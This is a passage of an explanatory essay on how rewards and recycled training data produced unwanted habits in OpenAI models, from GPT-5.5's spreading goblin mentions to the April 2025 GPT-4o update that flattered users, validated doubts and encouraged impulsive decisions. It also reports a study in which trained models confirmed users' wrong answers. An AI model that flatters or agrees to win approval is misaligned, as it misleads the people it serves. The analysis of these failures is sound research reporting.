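The figures are averages over three persona prompts. One prompt in the study copies the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, and a model trained only with that prompt also largely limited its goblin mentions to it. But when a model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, further training with a persona prompt raised the rate of goblin mentions outside that prompt from 46.4% to 68.0%. This resembles the parallel rise OpenAI saw.

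The experiment differs from OpenAI's training in important ways, since it used imitation instead of rewards and put a goblin in every example. But its results make it more plausible that a reward confined to the Nerdy prompt might have stayed mostly harmless if the models hadn't also learned to mention goblins in ordinary training.

### Answers that became training data

The models probably picked up goblins from their training data, because developers reuse model-written answers as training examples. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model is rewarded for being playful, some of the rewarded answers happen to mention a creature, and the model then mentions creatures more often. Some of its writing goes into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on that data mentions creatures even more readily.

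Suppose a chatbot mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and an answer with a goblin is 1.5 times as likely as any other to end up in the training data. Goblins then appear in about 1.5% of the data, and a model that imitates the data mentions them at the same rate. After five rounds of selection and training, the rate is about 7%. If goblin answers had no advantage in selection, the rate would stay at 1% however often developers reused the chatbot's answers as training data.

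Unlike in most of the earlier cases, the learner's mistake in this loop changes the next set of data, so collecting more answers from the same model would make things worse.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search did not measure how much those examples contributed to the model's habit of using the words. OpenAI would have had to train otherwise identical models with and without the examples to find that out.

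### Four fixes and a model that was already training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Retiring the personality only removed the prompt that most often brought out goblins. To address the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Filtering by word needs some care because the user may have asked about the creature. Most uses of "frog", for example, turned out to be legitimate.

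These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward signal and how much from reused answers.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. According to a report on Slashdot, it appears twice in the Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 but not in those for earlier models. Such a rule suppresses the words without changing what the model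 has learned. OpenAI also published a command that removes the rule for users who want the goblins back.

Outside evidence on GPT-5.5 is mixed. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model-testing site Arena, which saw creature words increase across GPT models in its own traffic, where no such instruction applied. The post's own tests found almost no sign of the habit. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post takes this as evidence against a training artefact, but one-word answers leave no room for metaphors, and if 1% of answers contained a goblin, a set of ten would include one only about 10% of the time. The results fit a habit that depends on context.

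A training penalty might have kept the habit from spreading beyond the prompt it was trained under. Zhao and colleagues penalised a model whenever its answers without a system prompt drifted from those of the original model. They trained it to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which the habit normally spreads to other prompts. With the penalty, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in another, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly in both. The method works only if the original model is free of the habit, so it would not have helped a model that had already learned to mention goblins from reused answers.

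OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". The company's guide for developers, *Using GPT-6*, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a list of expressions to ban, such as "delve" and "it's worth noting". It is mildly encouraging that the list includes no goblins or other creatures, but the guide gives no counts, and its warning shows that repetition across conversations is still a problem.

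### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

Unlike the Nerdy signal, which had a stated purpose, ratings from ordinary users can be about anything in an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

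In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of two post-mortems, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose someone shares a business plan, and the chatbot finds a mistake in the budget, explains it kindly and calls the plan brilliant. The person clicks thumbs up, perhaps because of the correction, the kindness or the praise. If the person had compared two answers, whatever both shared would cancel out, but a thumbs up rates only one answer. To separate the three explanations, the learner needs ratings of other answers, such as correct ones without praise and flattering ones with mistakes.

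Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows what can happen without such answers. They trained models on 1,000 conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it with praise. The user was always right, so the examples fit the rule "confirm correct answers" and the rule "confirm whatever the user proposes" equally well. When users then proposed wrong answers, models trained under a persona prompt confirmed them 67% of the time under that prompt and 46% under others. These models learned from examples instead of ratings, but the ambiguity is the same.

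Flattery also differs from a red packet or a goblin because people may really reward it. Someone who can't check a business plan may mistake agreement for accuracy, and even someone who can check it may enjoy the praise. A learner that puts weight on flattery would then have correctly inferred what led people to click, just as it would if they really preferred long answers. But people may later regret what they approved of at the time. OpenAI therefore said it would revise how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

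### How much the ratings were to blame

OpenAI's evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the rating signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the flattery. The company says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and "likely" amplified the shift. Reverting to the earlier version showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which part.

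The company proposed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that the main signal deducts 1 point for flattery and the ratings add 3. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.6 points. If they make up 30%, flattery raises it by 0.2. A signal that seems harmless at a low weight can therefore reverse what the model learns when its weight increases.

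To measure how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to train the updated model with and without them and count flattering answers in both versions. Because the changes may have interacted, it would ideally test every combination, which would require eight models even for just the three changes it names. Neither post-mortem reports even the first comparison. The evidence on goblins is better because OpenAI could count a word, compare answers to the same task and track how often the word appeared as training progressed.

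OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch. It tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but thumbs ratings were among the measures in such trials. A model that has learned to earn thumbs up will tend to do well on those ratings, whether or not its praise is deserved. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics are good.
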